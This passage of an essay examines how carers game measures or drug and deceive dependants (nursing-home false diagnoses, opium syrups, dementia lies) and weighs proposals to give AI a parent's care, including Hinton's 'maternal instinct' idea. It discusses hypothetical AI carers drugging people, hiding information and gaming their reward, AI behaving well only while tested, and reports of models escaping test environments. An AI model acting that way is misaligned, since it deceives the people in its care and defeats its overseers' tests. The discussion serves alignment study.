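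A home can lower its reported rate of antipsychotic use by giving fewer drugs or by diagnosing more residents with schizophrenia, because the measure excludes those residents. Suppose 30 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, and five of those 30 are the only residents diagnosed with schizophrenia. The reported rate is 25 out of 95, or 26%. If the home adds a schizophrenia diagnosis to the records of 20 of those 25, the rate falls to five out of 75, or about 7%, although every resident takes the same drugs as before.

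Some nursing homes lowered their reported rates of antipsychotic use by diagnosing residents with schizophrenia, which excluded them from the count. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) describes one home whose reported rate fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff added diagnoses. Staff at two homes said company officials had told them to diagnose schizophrenia in anyone on antipsychotics who had one of more than 200 other conditions, including epilepsy and coma. Elsewhere, nurses "corrected" assessments they had already sent to the regulator. Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood, but one medical director diagnosed it in a 77-year-old he had not seen, and said he did so because he had prescribed the drug.

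The false diagnoses did further harm. Staff sometimes attributed symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia before anyone had tested for infection. Families learned of the diagnosis from inspectors, and a court-appointed guardian worried that she could not report properly to the court.

The number of homes that cheated is disputed. Chen and Grabowski found that insurance claims supported only 54.8% of the schizophrenia diagnoses that homes reported. Where both the homes' reports and the claims showed an antipsychotic, the regulator's measure counted 63% of cases. It would have counted 79% if the regulator had accepted only diagnoses that appeared in both records. However, a missing claim does not prove that a diagnosis was false, because some insurers' records are incomplete.

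However, a study by Theresa Shireman, summarised in Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*, found no rise in new diagnoses of this kind among residents with dementia after the 2012 and 2015 policies. Her method suits a change that most homes make at about the same time, but it could miss a practice that spread gradually or was confined to certain companies. Her result still makes it unlikely that the fall in reported use was mostly due to misleading record-keeping.

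CMS began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses in 2023 and can cut a home's quality rating to one star for inaccurate ones. According to California DHCS's *SNF ASP Policy Letter 26-001*, the measure has also used insurance claims since 28 January 2026. This will catch homes that falsify only their own assessments, but a doctor willing to invent a diagnosis can also put it on a claim. The Spokesman-Review reports that CMS is also considering whether to let homes stop reporting drugs they can show they used appropriately.

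### Soothing syrups and lobotomy

Carers sedated people long before anyone published star ratings. Nineteenth-century parents gave crying babies syrups containing opium or morphine, such as Godfrey's Cordial in England and Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup in the United States. The syrups stopped the crying but killed some of the babies. Most of these parents presumably loved their children, but the makers did not have to disclose the ingredients, and a drugged baby looks much like a contented one. A 1906 American law made manufacturers declare morphine on the label.

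In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced an operation that cut connections in the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients, for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 1949. American doctors performed versions of it, called lobotomy, on tens of thousands of people. Defenders argued that overcrowded asylums had little else to offer and that many patients became calm enough to go home. Critics replied that the calm often came with apathy and a loss of personality, so both sides could have been describing the same patients. Doctors, staff and relatives usually judged whether the operation had worked, and a passive patient is easier to look after and less likely to complain. In the 1950s chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, largely replaced the operation.

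### How much happiness to allow

Deep brain stimulation comes closer to what Olds did to his rats. Surgeons implant electrodes in a patient's brain, and a doctor adjusts the current. One use is treating severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, and stimulating some of the sites that help with it can also make people very happy.

*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients. After a change in stimulator settings, usually an increase in voltage, seven of them had periods of unusually high mood and energy that lasted about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed these periods and wished they had gone on longer, though two found them a bit "too much".

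Doctors do not normally leave patients in this state. Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins published a case in 2012 in which a patient asked for a higher setting because it made him feel happier, and his doctor refused. One argument for refusing is that very high moods can make people reckless, and that a patient who is already euphoric may not judge this risk well. The argument against is that he was an adult asking to change his own feelings, as Olds's pain patients had done. A doctor could partly answer both arguments by asking the patient again after he has lived for a while at a lower setting.

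Doctors also use signs of happiness when they adjust deep brain stimulation. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* explains that a smile or a burst of mirth during adjustment may indicate a well-chosen electrode contact and current. But nobody yet knows whether these reactions predict how well the treatment will work, and the current may produce the outward signs of emotion directly. A doctor who turned up the current until the patient smiled most would be acting like Bostrom's superintelligence. In practice, side effects limit the current, the treatment is for the obsessions, and the patient can tell the doctor how he feels.

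### Lies to people with dementia

Most research on lying in dementia care asks carers what they remember saying, but *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) used direct observation. The lead researcher worked as a nurse on two hospital wards in north-east England and recorded 250 lies by 63 staff in 338 hours, about three every four hours. The researchers counted anything short of the whole truth as a lie, so the total includes fake money, soft toys that staff treated as live animals and the habit of calling patients "pet".

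Blatant lies were the largest group, and staff had planned none of them. When a patient kept asking for her mother, a healthcare assistant told her that her mother was at home and fine. A nurse offered a patient "a little drink" that was paracetamol. Another nurse, visibly irritated, told a patient who refused painkillers that her daughter had phoned to insist on them. The patient let the nurse put the tablets in her mouth and later spat them out.

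Murray and colleagues conclude that lies can help, and that the patient's response depends on the teller's motive and warmth. They judge the results mainly by whether the patient settles or cooperates. The drink of paracetamol succeeded by that test, but a carer who speaks kindly can also get a patient to swallow something she has good reason to refuse.

Staff who lie usually say they do it for the patient. *Therapeutic lying* reports a survey of Brazilian speech and language therapists, most of whom had told such lies and thought them relatively ethical. Their reasons included calming an agitated patient and sparing her the stress of memory loss, but also getting her to take medicine and stopping her from leaving the building. *Care That Matters* describes nursing-home staff who hid medicine in yogurt. Some felt they had to keep up lies that relatives had started. When one resident wanted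 to leave to find her husband, who had died years earlier, staff told her he was at the cottage with their son.

*To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone considered lying with the intention to deceive unacceptable, but found a "good lie" or "white lie" acceptable in certain circumstances. According to Murray and colleagues, an inquiry by Britain's Mental Health Foundation advised carers to start from the truth, but said that they need not keep repeating a truth that causes distress and may lie as a last resort.

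As with Paro, it matters whether the person has a decision to make that depends on the truth. A widow who forgets within minutes that her husband has died grieves again each time she is told, and she can do nothing with the information. A resident who asks for a sandwich but gets yogurt with a pill hidden in it loses a choice she could still have made. The Mental Health Foundation's advice therefore fits the widow's case better than the resident's.

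### Restricting choices for someone's own good

Nursing-home staff may overrule residents because it saves work. Experiments can remove that motive. In one published in 2021, the economists Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels had some participants decide which options others could choose from. The options were smaller sums of money paid sooner and larger sums paid later. Many participants removed the smaller, sooner payments, even though they could have offered advice instead, and they believed that this helped the other person.

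Ambuehl and colleagues also found that participants seemed to want others to live up to the participants' own ideals, so someone who admired patience imposed patience. The choices did not fit another explanation, that people were protecting others from temptations they struggled with themselves. Participants gained nothing by interfering, and their mistake, if it was one, was to assume that what they valued was also good for a stranger.

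An earlier Swedish experiment by Fredrik Jacobsson, Magnus Johannesson and Lars Borgquist found something similar. People could give money or nicotine patches to smokers with diabetes, and were more generous with the patches. Smokers who wanted to quit could have bought patches with the money, and those who did not want to quit were better off with money by their own standards, though their doctors might have thought patches were better for them.

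The sums in these laboratory studies were small, and no participant had to face the person they restricted. Still, participants with good intentions overruled people, and those intentions may have encouraged them to.

### Choosing a pleasant illusion for a stranger

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes on their brain. Nozick expected people to refuse it, and took this as evidence that we want more than pleasant feelings. If he was right, wireheading someone deprives them of things they value.

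Dan Weijers later asked people to choose for somebody else. In the version that Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reproduces, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in such a machine without knowing it, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now spend the rest of his life either in the machine or in reality, and he will forget having chosen. Participants had to ignore the effects on other people and answer: "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself in this situation?" Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, people again chose for themselves:

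| Whose life, and on what terms | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, in Nozick's original story | 79 | 16% |
| Boris's, if he is much happier in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris's, if he is equally happy either way | 81 | under 10% |
| Their own, if they are much happier in the machine | 140 | 42% |
| Their own, if family and friends have also entered machines | 101 | 68% |

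Only part of the difference between the first two rows comes from choosing for someone else. Weijers attributes about 16 percentage points to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to Boris already spending half his time in the machine. People are therefore somewhat more willing to accept an illusion for a stranger than for themselves.

The last two rows suggest that close relationships matter. When people imagined that everyone close to them had already gone, most no longer minded leaving reality. Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more willing to enter, though he warns that he tested many variables, so some of the links may be due to chance.

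The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that people also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. The same entry reports that when Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people accepting rose from 29% to 53%. Like the robot's drugged tea, the pill changes how someone feels but not how she perceives the world.

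Together, the answers suggest that people give reality some weight, but that enough extra pleasure can outweigh it. None of these studies tested whether participants would put Boris in the machine without asking him. Someone who thinks the machine is best for him may still think it wrong to decide for him.

### Where carers game and where they don't

Care homes that sedated quiet residents had a record of disturbances and a public rating, neither of which measured residents' comfort. Doctors who adjust brain electrodes could also aim for a single sign, but they check other things too, and the patient can describe what the sign misses.

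Sedation also saves time, since explaining a change of clothes to a frightened woman takes longer than giving her a pill. A psychiatrist at one of the inspected homes said that a resident would have done fine without the drug, but that the staff lacked the manpower to deal with his behaviour.

Close ties seem to protect people less than one might expect. The Michigan sons fought the sedation that the home wanted, but loving parents bought the syrups. Murray and colleagues cite Blum's four-year study of family carers, which found that they routinely deceived relatives with dementia, mainly to control their behaviour. These carers were husbands, wives and children who had plenty of affection for their relatives but often little help.

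In the worst cases, the person could not effectively object. Babies could not say what the syrup did to them, and lobotomy could leave people too apathetic to protest. Many nursing-home residents cannot understand what staff are giving them or persuade anyone to stop. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

There is much less evidence about competent adults living with people who love them. Drugging a husband's tea to keep him cheerful is probably rare, but cases would be hard to detect because nobody inspects private homes and a husband who never finds out cannot report it.

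## Why most people do not drug or deceive those they love

A woman whose husband has been low for a year could secretly put a pill in his coffee. She wants him to be happier, she makes the coffee, and he trusts her. If people rarely do this, as seems to be the case, the reason might be their feelings, what they have learned to want for others, evolution, or just the difficulty of doing it and getting away with it. These explanations have different implications for a carer with much more power than she has.

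### Sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's proposal, thinks the brain runs a kind of reinforcement learning, with an inborn reward function that makes pain bad and food good. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he argues that part of this function responds to other people. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant when a friend, or someone we admire, seems happy and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when such a person seems to think well of us and unpleasant when they seem to think badly of us.

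Sympathy Reward alone would have much the same flaw as the home robot's count of smiles. Byrnes says Sympathy Reward gives people some motive to put an unhappy friend in an experience machine against his wishes, or to slip a magically effective antidepressant into his drink if one existed. Approval Reward discourages both, because the friend and most people whose opinions matter to us would be horrified to find out. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is usually stronger, so most of us don't want to do these things.

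But a friend who never finds out cannot disapprove. Byrnes's answer is that people can get a reward, or a punishment, merely by thinking. Suppose a woman's brain has an inborn detector that makes her afraid when a big spider comes into view. If her fear depended on the detector alone, closing her eyes would make her feel better at once, and she would learn to deal with spiders that way. Byrnes proposes that another part of the brain learns to predict the detector's response from whatever she is thinking about, and that this prediction can itself set off the fear. Knowing that a spider is near has a lot in common with seeing one, so she stays afraid with her eyes shut.

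A friend's illness can likewise upset us when he is in another city, and imagining his disgust at the drugged drink can be unpleasant even if he will never know. The home robot had no such mechanism, so it could avoid the penalty for the woman's weeping by turning its camera away.

Thinking about a suffering friend is still unpleasant, which gives people a motive to stop. Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond, and he thinks people drift into all of them because it makes them feel better. Take a son whose mother has dementia:

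- He doesn't think about her, and phones less often.
- He thinks about her without any vivid sense of her as a person, perhaps as a list of prescriptions and bills.
- He comes to see her as an enemy who is being difficult on purpose.
- He comes to see her as unimportant, which weakens his sympathy without removing it.
- He persuades himself that she is doing well when she isn't.

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that we like to imagine others admiring our compassion, that anxiety draws our attention back to the friend, and that love and an inborn interest in other people also play a part.

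All of this is a hypothesis. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes attributes both rewards to a single "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but nobody has yet identified this circuit. He is confident about some of the general learning mechanisms he describes, but calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". In June 2026 he advised people not to bother reading his earlier essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, because his thinking had changed so much.

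One reader of *Social drives 1* questioned the idea that people enjoy an enemy's suffering, citing a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. Respondents might not act as they said they would, and a desire for approval could explain their answer. But a theory that can explain almost any act of kindness by a desire for approval is hard to test.

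### A wider idea of the child's good

A mother's reward may come from many signs, such as her baby's smell, his laugh and, years later, his report that school went well. A single idea, that her child is well, predicts all of them. Her brain may learn to value that idea for itself, so she acts on it rather than on any one sign. Byrnes calls a learned goal like this a desire.

If this is right, a mother would have no interest in fixing a smile on her child's face, and would take him to be vaccinated even though he cries. She would also go on caring if she lost one of the signs of how he is doing, as a mother who goes blind does. Some birds depend more rigidly on particular signs. In one experiment, deafened turkey hens killed their own chicks, apparently because a hen recognises her chicks by their cheeping. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks much bigger than themselves, partly because a cuckoo's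 rapid begging call sounds like a whole nest of young warblers.

Byrnes's own theory raises a difficulty for this explanation. He holds that the brain never stops learning, and that a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. Suppose a father's small daughter often cries at the park and is always calm with a tablet. If her calm rewards him as much as her delight in the swings, his idea of a good afternoon should gradually shift towards the tablet. He will keep a wider idea of a good afternoon only if other things reward it, such as watching her learn to climb. The explanation therefore works best when a carer's rewards have many sources that are hard to fake all at once.

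A learned idea of someone's good can also be mistaken. Byrnes notes that people, especially those who are socially inattentive, may want a friend to be in situations that they themselves would enjoy. Similarly, in experiments by Ambuehl and colleagues, patient participants imposed patience on strangers. A broad idea of another person's good can stop us from drugging them but still lead us to overrule them.

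### What evolution favoured

Parents left more descendants if their children survived, learned to find food and raised children of their own. A parent who kept a child blissful and helpless would have had few grandchildren. If people inherited their feelings about children from the parents who left more descendants, those feelings should favour competence over contentment. We would then expect parents to worry about a child who is unusually quiet, take pride in his first steps, and put up with his tears when they wean him.

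The psychologist Daniel Batson thinks these feelings extend far beyond the family. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he argues that parental care is the most likely evolutionary source of our concern for strangers. He describes human parental care as more flexible and more concerned with the future than that of most or all other mammals, and notes that people extend it to pets.

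In 2005, Batson and colleagues tested whether concern for strangers grows out of parental care or depends on similarity to oneself. They had undergraduate women read about a patient with a badly broken leg, who was a student, a small child, a dog or a puppy, depending on the version. Concern should be strongest for those who resemble children if it grows out of parental care, and for the student if it depends on similarity. The women reported less concern for the student than for any of the others.

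Evolution favoured leaving more descendants, which can come at the expense of a particular child. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a parent is equally related to all her children, while each child is more closely related to himself than to his brothers and sisters. Selection can therefore favour a mother who weans a child sooner than is best for him so that she can have another. Selection also could not prepare people for things their ancestors never encountered, such as opium syrups that quieten babies.

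### Difficulty, law and reputation

Perhaps carers would drug or deceive those they love if they could make it work. No existing drug reliably keeps an unhappy person happy for years. Antidepressants usually take weeks to work and don't help everyone, while opiates cause drowsiness and dependence and can kill. A husband given a drug secretly might taste the pill, feel strange and go to his doctor. A daughter whose parents deceived her throughout her childhood can find out as an adult and stop visiting.

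If this view is right, people will drug others more often when it is easy and the other person cannot object. The syrups and the sedation in nursing homes fit this prediction. They also fit a view based on approval, because parents could buy the syrups openly and nursing-home staff had a doctor's prescription.

Fear of the consequences may also hold people back. In most countries it is a crime to secretly drug a competent adult, and a wife who did it would also lose her reputation if the neighbours found out. If fear were the main reason, people would drug those they love whenever they were sure nobody would know, but this is hard to check.

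Law and reputation also leave something unexplained. People presumably made secret drugging a crime because they already thought it was wrong. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes mental mechanisms by which people learn the rules of those around them, follow those rules and punish anyone who breaks them, much of it automatically. A woman who has absorbed a rule this way may keep it even when she is alone in her kitchen. This is close to what Byrnes means by approval, and both accounts imply that her restraint depends on which rules she absorbed. When Moniz shared a Nobel Prize for his operation, a doctor who cut into a patient's frontal lobes could expect his colleagues' respect.

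### Helpers who could leave

People have long asked whether anyone ever wants another's good for its own sake. Thomas Hobbes, among others, thought people help others to benefit themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls the dispute largely empirical, and Batson spent much of his career on experiments meant to settle it.

His best-known experiment, published in 1981, separates two motives. A person who sees someone suffer may want the suffering to stop, or may only want to stop seeing it. In the first case we would expect her to help even if she could walk away, and in the second we would expect her to leave.

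Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023) describes the procedure. Forty-four women at the University of Kansas watched a video of a young woman called Elaine receiving what looked like electric shocks. Elaine was working with the researchers, who had rigged a draw so that she always got the shocks and the participant always watched. A questionnaire made Elaine seem to have either much or little in common with the participant, which was meant to raise or lower her empathy. The researchers told half of the women that they could leave after two of the ten rounds, and the others that they would have to watch them all. They then offered each woman the chance to take Elaine's place. The table shows how many agreed:

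| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike her | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like her | 91% | 82% |

Women who had little in common with Elaine mostly helped when it was the only way to stop watching her, while women who felt close to her helped either way, at rates of 91% and 82%. With 11 women in each group, that difference is one person. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic gave consistent results.

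One objection, suggested by Byrnes's claim about thinking, is that a sympathetic woman who left the room would keep thinking about Elaine, so she might take the shocks only to get rid of the thought. In 2009 Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget a student's appeal for help, and others that they would remember it. Those who felt strong empathy were about as willing to help in either case.

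That result fits Tomasik's second kind of agent, which judges a plan by the goals it has now. A woman who now cares about Elaine dislikes the plan of leaving and forgetting, because Elaine would still be getting shocks. But the experiments don't show that she would respect Elaine's wishes. Nobody offered the participants a button that would make Elaine enjoy the shocks, and someone who wanted only to end Elaine's suffering might have pressed it. Batson's results suggest why people with strong sympathy do not look away, as the robot does by turning its camera, but they don't explain why most people would not drug a loved one's tea.

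Other studies in this tradition examined whether people help others to gain approval. Atlantic Books' *Altruism notes Ch12* (2017), the endnotes to a book on altruism, reports that people with little empathy help only when they fear criticism for not helping, while those with strong empathy help even without that fear. This suggests that approval is not the main reason people with strong empathy help. However, Byrnes would say that a person acting in private can still imagine what others would think, which experimenters cannot easily prevent.

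### Rats that free their cagemates

Rats also help one another, and researchers can control their circumstances more closely. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats learned to open a container that trapped a cagemate. When a second container held chocolate chips, they opened both and often left some chocolate for the other rat. In a later study, rats given an anti-anxiety drug mostly failed to free a trapped rat but still opened the container of chocolate. This suggests that rats help partly because another rat's distress upsets them.

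A rat that is upset may only want the upsetting thing to stop. In 1963 J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley found that rats would press a bar to turn off a recording of another rat's squeals, but pressed it more to turn off plain noise. Other researchers have argued that rats open a container holding a trapped rat because they want company. If rats help only to end a noise or to have a companion, muting the trapped rat or finding another companion would satisfy them as well as freeing it.

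The reward a parent gets from its young can be very strong, but it may not last. In 2001 Brandi Mattson and colleagues let mother rats choose between a chamber they associated with their pups and one they associated with cocaine. About a week after giving birth, the mothers preferred the pups' chamber, but by about two weeks most preferred the cocaine chamber. This makes sense if evolution matched the reward to the pups' need, since young rats are nearly independent at three weeks. The pattern is a poor model for the lifelong concern many people feel for their children, which may depend more on learning.

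### People who avoid feeling

Byrnes's account of looking away predicts that people will avoid empathy when it hurts. The review *Empathy at the Gates* (2022) cites evidence that people often avoid empathy when they see it as hard work or when helping would be too great a burden, and that they accept the burden more willingly for relatives.

Much of this evidence comes from a card game called the empathy selection task (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, 2025). On each turn, the player chooses between a deck for which she must try to feel what a pictured person feels and one for which she only describes the picture. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), a comparison group of 24 healthy people rated feeling as harder work than describing (3.23 against 2.35), but those who found it especially hard were not clearly less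 likely to choose it (the correlation was −0.09). *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) also found that how hard or unpleasant people rated empathy did not predict how often they chose it. With groups this small, neither study can rule out a moderate effect, but both suggest that effort alone is a poor explanation for people's choices.

The support that the other person seems to offer may matter more. In *Absence and Presence of Human Interaction* (2020), lonely people chose empathy more often than others did. They found it no easier, but they felt more supported by the people they chose to empathise with (5.02 against 3.50). If carers are similar, the people who cannot smile back or thank them are at the greatest risk of neglect. However, all of these studies let participants choose between decks of cards showing strangers, and a daughter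 looking after her father does not have that choice.

### When the carer is much stronger

A carer far more capable than the person it cares for would avoid most of the difficulties that stop the wife with the pill. It could make a drug that worked, hide the taste and keep the husband from his doctor. Law and reputation would restrain it only as long as somebody could catch and punish it. Evolution would not protect people from such a carer unless its makers imitated evolution by selecting carers for how well people's lives turn out over many years, and even then a carer might learn to perform well only during selection. A carer's learned idea of someone's good could survive an increase in its power. But a carer with more options will also discover more ways to earn the same reward without serving that good, and continued learning could then erode the idea.

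Approval is harder to assess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeing her husband cheerful is worth 5 to the wife, his finding out would be worth −100, and the mere thought of what he would say is worth −2. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that he will find out, drugging him is worth 5 − 10 − 2 = −7, so she doesn't do it. For a carer with the same values but a one in a thousand chance of discovery, it is worth 5 − 0.1 − 2 = 2.9, so the carer drugs him. If the thought alone were worth −6, neither would do it, however small the chance of discovery. When discovery is very unlikely, approval therefore prevents drugging only if shame that doesn't depend on getting caught is stronger than the pull of sympathy, and stays stronger.

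Byrnes debates this with himself in a later essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught. His pessimistic side replies that a superintelligence could make plans in which getting caught was inconceivable, and then nothing would hold it back. His optimistic side answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom nobody can deceive or brainwash. He adds that, on reflection, he is honest mainly because he takes pride in it, and that he worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if something sets them up in the right way.

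An agent that wants approval can also game it directly. People tell flattering lies to win approval, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that a chatbot can win it with flattery too. The robot that hides the hospital letter would get the woman's thanks for a pleasant afternoon. In Byrnes's essay, the pessimist imagines a superintelligence that wants people to admire it, so it brainwashes them into adoring fans and alters their brains so that they can adore it more. In the coffee example, a carer that could make the husband glad to be drugged would replace the loss of 100 with a gain. Byrnes also suspects that a learner finds it easier to seem honest than to be honest, because people react to the impression it makes.

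Parents are far stronger than their babies and mostly treat them well, but babies grow up, and other adults are watching. Pets may be a better test of how people treat those in their power, since they never outgrow that power and cannot tell anyone how they feel. Many people love their pets, feed them, pay their vets and grieve when they die. They also confine and neuter them. Over generations, breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs the flat, babyish faces that buyers like, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe as a result. In 2012 Rowena Packer and colleagues reported that 58% of owners whose dogs had this breathing disorder said their dog had no breathing problem.

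## Proposals to give AI a parent's care

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI companies give superintelligent systems "maternal instincts", so that they care for people as parents care for their babies. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

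### Hinton's mother and baby

*‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any intelligent agent to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doubts that people can keep AI systems submissive once those systems are much smarter than people. The only example he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby".

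A superintelligence might rewrite its own code, but Hinton thinks most of these AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they won't want us to die. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he compared them to a mother whose baby cries at night. She may wish she could sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. Tomasik's second kind of agent would reason the same way, but it would also preserve a badly designed instinct.

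Hinton has repeated the proposal many times without adding much detail. In a Toronto talk in spring 2026, he said that AI must care more about us than about itself, and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). He returned to Ai4 in August, a month after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. He said there that people would not keep control of such systems simply by outthinking them (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

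Hinton leaves open how anyone would build a maternal instinct into AI, as he conceded in 2025, according to madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*. He has since given one hint, in HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*, by asking whether you would teach your child to read from the diaries of serial killers, suggesting that developers should choose training text as carefully as parents choose books. Choosing text carefully may not be enough, because a model can pick up traits from text that looks harmless. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one language model picked up another's traits by training on its output, even when the output was only number sequences, if the two models shared a base model or closely resembled each other.

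Hinton also doesn't specify what the instinct would aim for. One of his Toronto slides mentioned wanting humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Happiness is the reward that Hibbard proposed in 2001. The goal of realizing people's potential would count against drugging them into contentment, but someone has to judge what a person's potential is, and if the AI is the mother, it would make that judgment.

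The comparison also exaggerates how much a baby controls. His mother gets up when he cries, but she decides what to do about it. He can't refuse a vaccination or choose where to live. Responding to a baby's cry can even harm him, as it could when parents bought opium syrup to quiet their babies.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*. LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) had already presented his approach as a way to make AI steerable and safe. Engineers would build a system that can act only to complete the goals people give it, within limits wired into its design. The two main limits would be submission to humans and empathy. LeCun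 would also add many simple limits, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

Hinton expects submission to fail, but LeCun builds it into his proposal. If submission worked, the home robot would have to unlock the front door when the woman told it to. But it would not have to hand over the hospital's letter, because she can't give orders about a letter she doesn't know exists.

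The simple limits are fairly easy to check, since a sensor can measure the distance between a knife and a person. Empathy is much harder to check. If engineers measured it by the woman's expression, the robot could satisfy the measure by drugging her tea. Engineers would also have to decide which limit comes first when she orders the robot to bring something that will make her ill.

### Biology, motherhood and dependence

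The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have, as Boran (2026) reports in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*. Boran adds that machines can at best simulate care, and that simulated care may not last when incentives change. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* summarises a response that agrees with Thagard but treats biochemistry as only part of the problem. According to the response, emotional beings care for each other without calculation, whereas simulated emotion is often strategic.

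The point about biochemistry seems weaker than the point about strategy. A baby needs his mother to feed him and keep him safe, and a machine might do this reliably without feeling anything. If Byrnes is right that the brain computes something like a reward for sympathy, software might compute it too. But a system that acts caring because it gains by doing so is dangerous, since it may stop when the gain stops, and it would be hard to detect. In Tenerife, Hinton himself warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, in which an AI system recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts.

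Boran objects that the metaphor is sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She adds that a small, privileged group builds these systems, whatever its mix of men and women, and she prefers governance and accountability to an AI mother. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that maternal instinct exists in the form Hinton's proposal needs. Many women feel no immediate connection with their newborns, and research finds that mothers often learn the attachment over time.

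This objection to the metaphor is also a problem for engineers. If mothers come to love their babies partly by looking after them, among people who expect them to, engineers have no single instinct to copy. Hinton also mentioned the social pressure on mothers, but such pressure would hardly restrain a much more powerful machine.

Others object that the proposal treats adults like infants. Hinton has said that we need AI mothers because "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire your mother". But being able to dismiss a bad carer is an important protection for an adult. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

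*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) describes what people might lose to advanced AI in general. It starts from Stuart Russell's fear that people who leave their work to machines will forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they could lose something more basic, the ability to care about anything. He treats this ability as a set of skills that need practice, such as putting a vague worry into words, or committing to a person or project without knowing how it will turn out. If an AI assistant writes a woman's difficult letter to her sister, she may never work out what she wanted to say. An AI that acted like a tireless mother and anticipated every need would remove many occasions to practise these skills.

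Hinton answers that the alternative is worse: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." This is a reason to prefer a motherly AI to a hostile one, but it doesn't settle what kind of mother to build, including whether she should want people to become independent, as most parents want for their children.

### Gopnik on helping others choose their goals

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also takes raising children as a model for AI, but with people as the parents. In her view, every generation has faced the problem of creating intelligent beings who share its values and can also reject them. She argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* that carers solve it by passing on what they know while giving children a protected place to experiment and invent their own goals.

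She contrasts this with a contract, in which independent people trade one interest against another. A father, who has nothing to gain by bargaining with a helpless baby, extends his own interests to include the baby's. Teachers and therapists do something similar when they help people work out what they want, and they have to balance guidance against autonomy.

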